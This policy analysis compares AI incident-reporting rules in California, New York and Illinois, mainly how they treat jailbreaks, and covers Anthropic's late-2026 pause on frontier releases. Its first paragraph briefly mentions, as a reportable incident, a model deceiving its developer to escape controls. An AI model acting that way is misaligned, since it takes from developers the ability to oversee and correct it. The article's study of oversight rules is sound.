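California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". One kind is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Others involve death or injury after somebody tampers with a model's weights or the developer loses control of it. The only kind that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The list does not include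 a user deceiving a model, and even a jailbreak that caused an expensive attack on one hospital would normally not qualify.

SB 53 disregards the risk from information that people could easily find elsewhere, but unlike the severity scales, it usefully excludes other AI models as alternative sources. A company in California therefore cannot dismiss a danger merely because its competitors' chatbots are equally helpful. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that kept praising its safeguards after learning of a serious universal jailbreak could be breaking the law, even though it had no duty to report the jailbreak.

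New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, would have counted a critical failure of technical controls as a safety incident if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A universal jailbreak could have met that test. Later amendments narrowed the definition to one close to California's, so a jailbreak that causes no harm is no longer likely to count. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. This deadline is shorter than California's, but companies don't have to disclose more.

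Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. If it defines reportable incidents in the same way, Amazon's finding would not be reportable there either. The Illinois law differs in requiring audits. From 2028, large developers will need an independent audit every year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor with access to a company's records could check how it had graded jailbreaks reported by researchers, and whether it had fixed them as quickly as it had promised in its plan. But because the audits are yearly, an auditor might not examine a jailbreak from June until long after people had stopped using it.

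Twelve companies had published such plans by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The plans would be more useful here if a law also required prompt, confidential reports of jailbreaks above some level of severity, whether or not anyone had been hurt. Anthropic's promise to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks goes further than the incident rules in these laws, but it is voluntary, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

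### Holding back the next models

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Claude Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed available. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

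In June Anthropic had warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop every developer from releasing anything new, and five months later it stopped its own general releases. The two positions are compatible, because Anthropic had objected to a recall based on one minor finding and has always said that a model this capable needs strong filters before the public gets it. Delaying a release also disrupts customers much less than withdrawing a model, because no customer has built anything on an unreleased model.

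Under the pause, Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough. The pause does not bind OpenAI, Google or anyone else, and each week it lasts gives customers a reason to move to a competitor whose safeguards may be weaker. Anthropic could make the pause easier to trust by publishing the test its filters must pass and letting an outside evaluator run it.
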